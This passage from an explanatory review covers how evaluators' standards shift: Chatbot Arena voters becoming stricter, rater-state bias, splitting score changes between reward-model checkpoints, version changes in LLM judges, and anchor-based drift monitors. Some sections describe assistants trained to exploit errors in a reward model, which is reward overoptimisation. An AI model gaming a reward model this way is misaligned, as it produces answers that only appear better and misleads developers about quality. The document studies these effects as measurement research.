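| Prompt language, code, maths and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| The same, plus prompt length and whether the conversation had several turns | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts in single-turn conversations | 1.30 |
| Pairs of models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
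| Between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |

The first three rows are a staged decomposition like the one for the company's survey. Recorded changes in the prompts and conversations account for 0.14 points of the 1.71-point rise, or about 8%.

One language model had labelled the difficulty of all the prompts using the same criteria, so a change in the labels could not have come from a change of classifier. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that, in later data, the share of prompts labelled "instruction following" dropped largely because the site had switched to a stricter classifier. An analyst who used those labels as covariates would have mistaken the effect of the new classifier for a change in what people asked.

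Even consistent labels can omit much of what affects votes. The public log contains no prompt or answer text, and the recorded features explain only 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues therefore used a method by the economist Emily Oster to calculate how strong the unrecorded features would have to be to remove the rise. If those features were as closely related to the trend as the recorded ones, all the features together would have to explain 23% of the variation. If all the features together explained 10%, the rise would be 0.98 points a month. Full text would surely explain more than a few labels do, so a moderate reduction is plausible, but removing the whole rise would take a much larger change in the unrecorded features.

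A company can also change how it runs a model without changing the weights, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of answers. Answer length, which the log records, was stable by Chen and colleagues' test for only 8 of the 40 models they checked, even after they controlled for the opponent, the language and the length of the prompt. Answers by Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, grew by 5.9% a month, so something about the prompts or the way the site ran the models was changing. Pairs of length-stable models still show a rise of 1.16 points a month, but this is a third smaller than the main estimate and comes from only 42,103 votes.

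Changes to the voting page are a less likely cause. The share of "both are bad" votes shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the eleven major changes to the page's code, and by the same amount at comparison dates without a major change.

### The same voters and new arrivals

A change in who was voting could also explain the rise, just as a change in who buys a product can explain why its reviews fall. Chen and colleagues tested this by following individual voters over time and comparing the first votes of people who arrived in different months.

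Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, although this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. First votes became harsher by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. These results help to distinguish three simple explanations:

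| Assumption | Same voter over time | First votes, by month of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes, but newcomers are stricter | no rise | rise |
| Only voting on Arena makes people stricter | rise | no rise |
| Everyone becomes stricter at the same rate | rise | equal rise |
| Observed | +1.90 | +1.25 |

The same voters became stricter over time, and later newcomers were also stricter than earlier ones, so neither a change in who voted nor experience on Arena can fully explain the rise. Votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than other votes in the same month. After controlling for the number of earlier votes, the same voter's rate of "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.50 percentage points a month.

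The 1.90 and 1.25 trends can reflect the same change, so it would be wrong to add them or to divide either by 1.71 to get a share of the rise. If everyone became stricter by 1.5 points a month, for example, the overall, same-voter and first-vote trends would all be 1.5. The estimates also come from different people, pairs and months.

The trend in first votes combines changes in raters' standards with changes in who was voting. People who arrived in 2024 may have been stricter because they had already used good assistants elsewhere, or because they were different kinds of people from those who arrived in 2023. More data from the same log would not fully separate these explanations. The calendar month is the month of arrival plus the time since arrival, so no regression can separate the linear effects of all three.

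The voter identifiers add some uncertainty because the site derived them from network addresses. People in an office or university may share one address, so a change in who votes there could look like one person becoming stricter. A returning visitor with a new address would count as a new voter, so the trend in first votes would include some votes from people who had already used Arena. Both errors make it harder to separate old voters from new ones, although neither would obviously create a rise in standards by itself.

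#### Why voters might become stricter

If adaptation-level theory is right, voters' standards should rise slowly as they get used to better models. A contrast effect would instead make voters harsher just after seeing a strong model. Chen and colleagues could test for a contrast effect because the site chose the models for each comparison. An extra 100 rating points for the better model in a voter's previous comparison changed the chance of a "both are bad" vote by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09.

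This result is compatible with slow adaptation but doesn't confirm it. The log doesn't record what other assistants people used. The average rating of models on Arena also rose almost linearly, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over those months.

Voters might also have widened their idea of a bad answer as terrible answers disappeared. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports an experiment in which people widened their idea of mental illness when clear symptoms became rarer, though the effects were small. However, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people more often become cautious about reporting targets that are rare, and that the direction of the effect can depend on whether they are told if they were right. Nobody has tested either effect on Arena votes.

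The votes also can't show whether people raised their threshold or noticed more faults. If voters had read more closely, they might have identified the stronger model more often, but they didn't in 2024. This is only weak evidence for a higher threshold, because voters could notice more faults in both answers without changing which one they prefer. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish the two explanations.

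### Removing the shared rise

If standards rise for all models together, votes on some models can be used to correct votes on others. Chen and colleagues tried this for eighteen unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months:

1. Set aside every pair that includes the model.
2. Use the remaining pairs to estimate how the share of "both are bad" votes changed from month to month.
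3. Subtract those monthly changes from the votes on the model's own pairs.
4. Estimate the trend that remains.

Before the correction, the share rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen models, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked only its own model would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, although the share still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

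The correction removes anything that affects all the models equally. It would have worked just as well if prompts had become harder for every model, so its success doesn't show that the voters caused the rise. The unchanged models also kept receiving new prompts. Anchor items, which keep both the prompt and the answers fixed, are a stricter way to monitor changes in judgement.

A company needs the corrected trend to tell whether its model has deteriorated, but it should use the raw figure to tell whether people are satisfied today, because users with higher expectations are less satisfied with the same answer. Developers face the same choice when they combine labels from several years to train a model, because an answer that voters labeled "acceptable" in 2023 might have been rejected in 2024.

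### Arena votes since August 2024

More recently, raters have rejected both answers less often. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) examines votes on comparisons between Arena's top 25 models. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raters chose "both are bad" in about 17–20% of these votes. That share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest data.

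These are raw shares, and the models in the top 25 keep changing. The shares could mean that standards stopped rising, or that models improved faster than standards rose. Gostev says that people's prompts and expectations have also shifted. Repeating the regression with pair fixed effects on the newer votes would help settle the question.

LMArena has released about 140,000 newer conversations. The release includes the full text and "both are bad" votes, which would allow much better controls for prompts. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that see the earlier answers. About 30% of votes come from these continuations, so a comparison with older votes should use only the first vote in each conversation.

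### Inconsistent raters and the effect of their state

People's judgements also vary over much shorter periods. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Such random inconsistency makes votes noisier, but wouldn't cause a steady rise like the one on Arena.

Rater inconsistency can still be related to the average score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured inconsistency in PRISM and in a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering also changes who remains, so the shift could reflect differences between consistent and inconsistent raters as well as unstable judgements.

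Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long exposure to distressing material or stressful working conditions may change what paid raters prefer. They hypothesize that strained raters favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that delay practical advice.

Suppose a rater would normally prefer an answer with probability $p_0$, strain changes that probability by $\delta$, and a fraction $f$ of votes come from strained raters. The average becomes

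$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain raises the probability by 15 points and affects a fifth of the votes, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not remove this shift. If raters who work together tend to shift together, the average shift stays the same but becomes harder to estimate. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

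A reward model that fitted the 53% exactly would score the favoured answer 0.12 points higher than its rival. Training a language model on that reward can enlarge the effect. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

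The algebra follows from the assumptions, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation only for illustration. It is documented that content moderators and safety labellers have worked under conditions associated with sustained psychological strain. The hypotheses are that preference raters work under similar conditions, that strain changes their votes, and that any such change reaches the finished models.

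Chatbot Arena's voters are volunteers who choose their own prompts. In 2024, their absolute standards rose while their relative preferences stayed stable. Rater-state bias would change which of two answers people prefer, so the Arena results are not evidence for this proposal.

One of the proposal's five predictions is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires companies' private records of individual raters. The proposed pilot study uses public models and tests only whether its measures of emotional style are reliable and can detect differences between the models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest controlled studies that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. If researchers randomly assigned raters to those conditions and gave everyone the same pairs of answers, any systematic difference between the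 two groups' votes would be a standards effect caused by the conditions.

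## Comparing two reward-model checkpoints

A company often updates its reward model and its assistant around the same time, so the assistant's average score can change because the answers changed, the reward model changed, or both. Both saved checkpoints can score every answer, so an engineer can directly compute the counterfactual average, such as the new checkpoint's average score on the old answers. The calculation needs no covariates, regression or weights, and overlap is never a problem.

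Suppose an old and a new assistant answer the same prompts. Both checkpoints compare every answer with the same fixed reference answer, which cancels the arbitrary constants in their raw rewards. The average win shares are:

| | Old answers | New answers | Difference between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| New checkpoint | 0.44 | 0.59 | +0.15 |
| Difference between checkpoints | −0.06 | −0.03 | |

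The company reported 0.50 before the update and 0.59 after it. The other two cells split the rise of 0.09 in two ways:

$$0.59 - 0.50 = \underbrace{(0.62 - 0.50)}_{\text{composition: } +0.12} + \underbrace{(0.59 - 0.62)}_{\text{standards: } -0.03}$$

$$0.59 - 0.50 = \underbrace{(0.59 - 0.44)}_{\text{composition: } +0.15} + \underbrace{(0.44 - 0.50)}_{\text{standards: } -0.06}$$

As with groups of people, the split depends on which checkpoint's standards are used as the baseline. Both versions of the split show that the new answers are better and that the new checkpoint scores answers lower relative to the references. A company that looked only at the rise of 0.09 would understate the improvement in its answers by three to six points. Since the table has only four numbers, the company can report all of them.

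If the prompts changed too, the engineer can run the old assistant on the new prompts. This adds a column to the table and separates the change in prompts from the change in answers.

As with human raters, the comparison is more precise when both checkpoints score the same answers. If the difference between their win shares has a standard deviation of 0.2 across 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.006. The average difference of −0.03 is then about five standard errors from zero.

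### Answers trained against the old checkpoint

The old checkpoint does give the new answers 0.62, but the old raters might have rated them lower. If developers trained the new assistant against the old checkpoint, the training favoured both good answers and answers that the checkpoint overrates.

Suppose an assistant can write sixteen answers to a prompt, all as good as the reference, and the old checkpoint's scores for them contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring answer will be overrated by 0.88 points on average, which corresponds to a win share of 71% over the reference instead of the true 50%. A checkpoint whose errors are unrelated to the old one's would give the selected answers an average win share of 50%.

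Suppose the old raters would have given the new answers in the table a win share of 0.57. By their standards, the answers improved by 0.07, rather than the 0.12 measured with the old checkpoint. The new checkpoint's score of 0.59 is 0.03 lower than the old checkpoint's, but 0.02 higher than the old raters' would have been. An analyst who treated the old checkpoint as a record of the old raters' standards would therefore get the sign of the standards effect wrong.

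Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this problem in a simulation where a fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, so the standard never changed. They trained smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on the gold model's preferences, and then trained an assistant to score well on the smaller models. They repeated the cycle four times, each time collecting the gold model's preferences between the latest assistant's answers and training a new reward model from the same starting point.

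In the first round, the gold model's scores eventually fell sharply as training moved the assistant further from its original behaviour. The gap between the small and gold models' average scores narrowed over the four rounds, but by smaller amounts as they went on, and it never closed completely. Successive reward models therefore scored answers differently even though the same "rater" had supplied every label. A real company could see the same change and wrongly conclude that its raters had become stricter.

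The direct check is to have people compare a sample of the new answers with the references. If the old raters are no longer available, the engineer can train a second reward model on the old data with a different random seed and use it only for scoring. The assistant's training can't have exploited errors specific to this second model. But the two models may share errors from their common data, so a small difference between their scores would not rule out inflation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of their errors.

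### Why two checkpoints score the same answer differently

Two checkpoints can differ because different people labelled their training data. They can also differ because of the answers in that data, the base model, the length of training or the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the starting values of newly added weights and the order of the training examples.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. In each of four test sets, the ten scores for a typical preferred answer had a variance above 3.8, or a standard deviation of about two points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred.

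The difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied between models, so constant offsets don't explain all the disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as a difference in learned preferences. But some of the models may have used a larger scale, which would change the size of the difference without changing which answer scores higher.

The ten models also shared most of their weights. The researchers partly trained one model, froze its main body, then trained ten separate output layers, each of which turned the same 2,048 internal values into a score. A full retraining would change the rest of the model too, so these results show that seeds matter but don't measure how much two complete retrainings would differ.

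The base model can have a lasting effect on a reward model's scores. Ten leading reward models examined in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) differed widely in the scale and range of their scores for the same prompt. A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the base model's role directly. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings, then used them to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

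The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. This gap was widest early in training, narrowed over the first four saved checkpoints, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely remove the gap, and even that didn't close the gap between either group and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

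Successive checkpoints from one training run also differed. Between the first and last, "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model's ranking and "neighbors" fell, although the raters, data and base model stayed the same. One-word answers are a narrow test, and because Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds, their experiment doesn't measure variation between runs. But they found the same contrast between Llama and Gemma in the ten public reward models, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

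A change of base model can also affect the two-by-two table. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour answers written by their own base model, whichever data they trained on. Suppose the old assistant and the old checkpoint share a base model, as do the new assistant and the new checkpoint, and that this favouritism adds 0.015 to the win share whenever the scorer and assistant match. Only the 0.50 and the 0.59 would then include the extra 0.015. Without the favouritism, the new answers would lead by 0.135 at both checkpoints, so the two ways of splitting the gap would agree.

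### Crossed retraining

An engineer can find out how much of the change between two checkpoints came from the raters by retraining the reward model on each of the four combinations of prompts (old or new) and raters' labels (old or new). Each set of prompts includes the pairs of answers that the raters compared. Everything else, including the base model and the length of training, should stay the same.

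Suppose these retrained models give the old assistant's answers the following average win shares:

| Training prompts | Old raters' labels | New raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| New | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The new labels lower the win share by 0.05 with the old training prompts and by 0.04 with the new ones. The new prompts lower it by 0.02 with the old labels and by 0.01 with the new ones. Whether the labels or the prompts are changed first, the total is −0.06, which is the difference between the original checkpoints on the old answers. Most of the apparent strictness in this example therefore comes from the labels.

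Judging whether these effects are real requires knowing how much the results vary when only the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, treats retraining with a different seed as the control condition for any comparison. On a benchmark of about 1,000 questions, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of questions, so error bars based only on the choice of questions would have missed most of the uncertainty.

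In the example, suppose retraining with another seed changes the average win share with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 0.014, so one run per combination could not reliably detect the effect of the prompts. Five runs per combination reduce the standard error to 0.006. With five runs, the effect of the labels is clear and the −0.02 for prompts is probably real, but the −0.01 could still be chance. Testing more answers wouldn't help, because the seed affects a run's scores on all of them.

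Averages over several seeds show the usual effect of changing the prompts or labels. The two checkpoints the company used came from one run each, so part of the difference between them may come from chance rather than from changes to the data, and that part still affects users.

Twenty runs may take a lot of computing time. Banerjee and colleagues took 51 hours to train one reward model on four graphics processors, so twenty such runs would occupy the same machine for six weeks. The labels can be harder to obtain. New raters can label the old pairs, but even last year's raters won't necessarily apply last year's standards, because they may have become stricter, as repeat voters on Chatbot Arena did.

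The combination of new prompts and old labels is therefore often missing. The other three still give one complete split of the difference. In the example, changing the labels on the old prompts lowers the win share by 0.05, and then changing the prompts lowers it by 0.01. When both groups are available now, as with older and younger raters, researchers can collect all four combinations.

#### Evidence from retrained judges

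Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used a related design with LLM judges trained to pick the better of two answers. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones, then tested both kinds of judge on both kinds of answer. On one of their datasets, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the weaker models solved 17–26% and the stronger ones 42–50%.

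Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, so the labelling standard stayed the same and the experiment tested only the effect of changing the training answers. On the mathematics problems, retraining on the stronger models' answers always improved accuracy on such answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points. It affected accuracy on the weaker models' answers less, lowering it slightly under some training methods and raising it under others. A single figure for the effect of retraining would hide this difference, so the two-by-two table should keep old and new test answers separate.

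The study also suggests that a crossed design should control for which prompts each checkpoint was trained on and how the new checkpoint was trained. Most of the judges were less accurate on questions missing from their training data, even when all the test answers were new. If the test prompts appeared in only one checkpoint's training data, that checkpoint could have an advantage unrelated to its raters' standards. For two of the three base models, continuing to train the old judge on the newer answers worked about as well on those answers as training a new judge from scratch, but for the third, training from scratch worked better. A company that continued training its old checkpoint should therefore do the same in its retraining experiments.

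### Three version changes in LLM judges

The most detailed evidence on replacing an automatic scorer concerns LLM judges. Zhang and Yang derived research proposals from machine-learning conference submissions and had old and new versions of three open models score the same proposals. They report the change in average score in standard deviations, where a positive number means the new version is stricter. The 48 anchors in the table include proposals with and without known flaws, and the larger pool contains 220 other proposals (300 for Mistral).

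| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on larger pool | Turnover in top 30% | Rank correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 37% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 39% | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 59% | 0.18 |

Qwen and Mistral became more lenient in their newer versions, which contradicts the common assumption that newer judges are always stricter. Gemma's direction is uncertain because the 95% interval for its shift on the larger pool runs from −0.03 to +0.26. Three version changes are too few to show whether newer versions are usually more lenient.

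The average shift is also a poor guide to which proposals a judge would select. If a team kept the top 30%, changing the Qwen version would replace 37% of its selection. Changing the Mistral version would replace 59%, which is close to the 70% or so expected from two unrelated rankings.

Some turnover would occur even without a new version, because these judges' scores are partly random. Scoring the pool twice with the same judge replaced 24% of the selection for the old Qwen and 29% for the new one. Zhang and Yang estimate that the version changes added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

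Adding these estimates to the turnover within each version gives totals of about 38%, 52% and 34%. Only the Qwen total is close to the one in the table, so the ranking of the three changes by turnover depends on how the researchers count it. Ties may explain the discrepancy for Mistral, since the new version gave equal scores to 86% of pairs and the tie-breaking rule then largely determines the top 30%.

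#### Changes of origin, order and resolution

The three cases show different ways a judge's scale can change. A change of origin moves all scores up or down but keeps their order, so the analyst can convert old scores into new ones. A change of order makes some proposals overtake others, which no conversion of the old scores can reproduce. After a loss of resolution, the judge hardly distinguishes between proposals.

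Qwen's change was mainly a shift in the zero point of its scores. A conversion fitted to at least 40 proposals typically corrected about three quarters or more of the average shift, but even one fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in shifts between individual proposals.

Gemma changed mainly in how it ordered the proposals. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the top third. As in the coding-and-advice example, the sign of the standards effect depends on the mix of proposals. If one fifth were weak, two fifths middling and two fifths strong, the new version would be more lenient by 0.09 on average.

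The new version of Mistral lost resolution, and 93% of its scores on the larger pool had the same value. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed at turning its assessments into numbers. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same version still distinguished good code from bad. The problem was therefore specific to a particular combination of model, instructions and task.

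#### Giving both versions the same facts

Two versions of a model might give different scores because of differences in their subject knowledge. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave two versions each of Qwen and Gemma the same lists of facts about 128 proposals. The gap between versions shrank by 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.16. Irrelevant facts in the same format reduced the gap by at least as much, which suggests the format had more influence than the information.

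This makes a simple lack of background knowledge a less likely explanation, but the facts covered only about 5% of the defects that human reviewers had identified, so they would rarely have covered one that a judge missed. Short descriptions of likely defects covered 29% and appeared to reduce the gap for Qwen, but the effect did not recur in a planned replication with Mistral. Nobody tested facts chosen by experts.

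Zhang and Yang conclude that the new versions score differently but apply the same standard, though their own exploratory analysis gives some reason to doubt this. They had another LLM compare the two versions' written reasons for each proposal whose score had moved by at least one point. It found that the reasons were substantively the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. For Gemma and Mistral, the two versions cited different defects in most cases, so the new versions seem to have judged the proposals differently as well as using the scale differently. Nobody checked the LLM's comparisons against human ones.

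### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on a small set of anchors before using it, with about 200 calls to the models in total. The anchors should include known good and known flawed items. The audit has three steps:

1. Check resolution. If more than half of the scores fall on one value, or the average scores of good and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, do not use the new judge.
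2. Check order. If the old and new versions agree less with each other than each does with itself on a second pass, score the items again with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Check the origin. If the versions disagree about whether more than 10% of items pass the acceptance threshold, use the anchors to convert between their scales.

They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them on two new pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, while the larger DeepSeek model was more lenient than the smaller one by 0.42. For both pairs, the audit found no loss of resolution and recommended converting the scores.

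These tests applied only the thresholds for resolution and for disagreement about acceptance. They left out the check of order, which might have led to different advice. On the anchors, the rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 when each version scored the items again. Applied literally, the second step would have led to a recommendation to rescore before the audit reached the third step.

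Estimates based on anchors can also get the size of a shift wrong. They were too high for Gemma and Mistral but too low for GPT, where the shift was 0.73 on the larger pool. The two GPT versions made different acceptance decisions on 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool. Using the anchors to convert the old scores reduced the disagreement on the pool to 19%. About 24 well-chosen anchors were enough to diagnose the judges that still worked properly, but results near a threshold need a larger sample.

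### What carries over to reward models

The distinction between origin, order and resolution is useful for reward models, but it requires different measurements. An engineer should look at win shares instead of raw rewards to find a change of origin. A change of order is easiest to interpret among answers to the same prompt. For example, if the reward model is used to choose the best of sixteen candidates, the engineer can count how often the two checkpoints choose different ones.

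A loss of resolution is better tested with pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong than by counting repeated scores. If the old checkpoint ranks the correct answer higher in 90% of pairs and the new one does so in 55%, the new one has lost much of its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, even if its scores vary widely. Counting repeated scores could miss this loss because reward models produce decimal numbers, so two answers rarely tie even if the difference between their scores means nothing.

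The noise floor also has to be estimated differently, by retraining with other seeds. Scoring the pool twice would not measure chance variation, because an ordinary reward model gives the same answer practically the same score each time. The experiment with shared facts has no close equivalent, because such a model receives only a prompt and an answer and has not been trained to use a separate list of evidence. Crossed retraining addresses the corresponding question by changing the training data.

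The audit's 200-call limit matters less for reward models, which usually produce a score without writing an explanation. Engineers can often run both checkpoints on every available answer. Human votes are scarcer, and they are most informative on pairs where the checkpoints disagree about which answer is better. Votes on those pairs show which checkpoint agrees with the raters more often when the two differ, but they can't be used to estimate either checkpoint's overall accuracy, because the sample leaves out the pairs on which the checkpoints agree.

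## Telling a changed judge from a changed system with fixed items

A company that rents an LLM judge from a provider often has only the current version, and the provider may change or withdraw it. Sunkavalli (2026) lost access to one of the twelve essay-scoring judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* partway through the study, after its provider classed that version as "legacy". If the average score of the company's assistant falls, the company has to find out whether the assistant got worse or the judge changed, without being able to rerun the old judge as an engineer could rerun a saved checkpoint.

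Anchor items help distinguish a changed judge from a changed system. An anchor is a saved prompt and answer with a human label, which the current judge rescores at intervals. Changes to the assistant can't affect a saved answer. If the anchors' average score shifts by more than the judge's random variation, the judge must have changed, whether in its model, its scoring instructions or the way the provider runs it. The whole shift is therefore a standards effect.

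But a judge can change while the anchors' average score stays the same. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), two Gemini models scored the same 1,498 answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. Their averages differed by only 0.008, but 30% of the individual scores were different. A judge could also change only on topics the anchors don't cover.

### A bet against the unchanged judge

Li developed a monitor that checks the anchors continuously:

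1. Set aside the anchors and their human labels before monitoring starts.
2. Have the judge score every anchor, and record the average gap between its scores and the labels.
3. After every few items of ordinary traffic, draw one anchor at random and have the current judge score it.
4. Use the result to update a running bet that the average gap has changed.

The gap for draw $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

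$$g_i = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human label} + 1}{2}$$

If $g_0$ is the average at the start, a bet that the judge has become harsher begins with a wealth of 1 and grows or shrinks with each draw:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda_i\,(g_0 - g_i)\right]$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ may depend only on earlier draws. A second bet, with the sign reversed, grows if the judge becomes more lenient.

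Suppose $g_0$ is 0.5, the stake is always 2, and scores have five levels. A score one level below the human label multiplies the wealth by 1.25, a score one level above multiplies it by 0.75, and agreement leaves it unchanged. The bet is fair if the original judge scores a quarter of the anchors one level too low and another quarter one level too high. If a stricter judge scores half of them one level too low and none too high, the wealth typically grows by a quarter every two draws and reaches 100 after about 41 draws.

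By Ville's inequality, the wealth in a fair bet has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the bet runs and however often the engineer checks it. Li ran ten bets at once, two for each of five scoring criteria, and raised an alarm when the wealth in any of them reached 100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 10%.

An ordinary significance test lacks this protection. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so repeating it after every draw raises the chance of at least one. When Li repeated a z-test on a rolling window of draws from an unchanged judge, it gave a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams, compared with 3% for the betting test.

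The guarantee assumes that $g_0$ is exactly the unchanged judge's average gap. This was true in Li's experiments, which reused stored scores. A live judge gives somewhat random scores, so a baseline from one pass over the anchors contains some error. If the bet runs long enough, that error could cause a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the risk.

### Three verdicts and a race between alarms

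A second monitor watches the judge's scores on the assistant's new answers and raises an alarm if quality seems to have dropped in any combination of topic and criterion. Li combines the two alarms using a guard window of $W$ items:

- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm sounds before the system alarm, without it, or no more than $W$ items after it, the verdict is "judge".
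- If the system alarm sounds and the anchor alarm does not follow within $W$ items, the verdict is "system".

The window is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, which can set off the system alarm before the anchor alarm. If the anchor alarm then comes after the window closes, the company will wrongly conclude that the assistant changed. A longer window allows more time to detect a changed judge from the anchor scores, but it also delays the correct conclusion when the system has changed.

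Drawing anchors too rarely can make the rule useless. In one test, Li lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25. With 50 anchors and one draw per 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one draw per five items, it never did. The more frequent draws probably account for most of this improvement, because a larger set of anchors does not by itself produce more draws.

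The rule cannot report that the judge and the assistant both changed. Once the judge has changed, a drop in its scores on new answers is no longer good evidence about the assistant, so Li reports "judge" and draws no conclusion about the assistant's quality. The company can then have the current judge score a sample of answers saved from before the alarm. Comparing those scores with the current judge's scores for recent answers to the same prompts shows how the assistant changed by that judge's standards.

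### Results on simulated streams

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, using streams of 1,200 items assembled from stored scores. The judge changed at item 300. To make it stricter, Li kept the same Gemini model but told it to penalize every error and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. With 200 anchors, one draw per five items and a guard window of 300 items, the verdicts were:

| What changed | "None" | "System" | "Judge" |
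|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System only | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Judge only | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

Li counts the last two rows as 110 correct attributions out of 120. In 53 of those 110 runs, the assistant had also got worse, which the verdict "judge" does not indicate. The system monitor also missed 17 of the 60 cases in which only the assistant had got worse. With a narrower window of 50 items, the rule would have attributed the change to the system in 29 of the 120 runs with a changed judge, instead of 10.

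On a second dataset, TL;DR, which contains summaries of online posts, the stricter instructions lowered scores more than on HelpSteer2. The anchor alarm typically sounded 205 items after the change, compared with 370, and the rule never attributed the change to the system. Li's text gives this result as 240 of 240 runs, but the corresponding table has two rows of 60 runs each, which makes 120 of 120.

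Li also replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, to imitate a provider's unannounced update. The rule returned "judge" in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. A separate comparison gives 97% for HelpSteer2, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The rule never attributed the change to the system, but that error was easy to avoid with a more lenient judge, because the system monitor reacts only to falling scores. A more lenient judge is more likely to hide a real decline in the assistant, and the anchor alarm may then be the only warning.

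This setup used a cheap judge on every new answer and an expensive one on 30% of them, plus the anchors. It cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every new answer.

### Correcting the judge when the share of good answers shifts

Even an unchanged judge can mismeasure a change in the assistant, because the judge's average error depends on the share of answers that are good. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 75% of the anchors are good, the judge accepts $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 75\%$ of them and appears perfectly calibrated. If only 50% of the assistant's new answers are good, the judge accepts $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ of them, ten points above the true share.

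Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in 2025, compare five ways to estimate the true share. Applied to this example, they give:

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Report the judge's acceptance rate | 60% |
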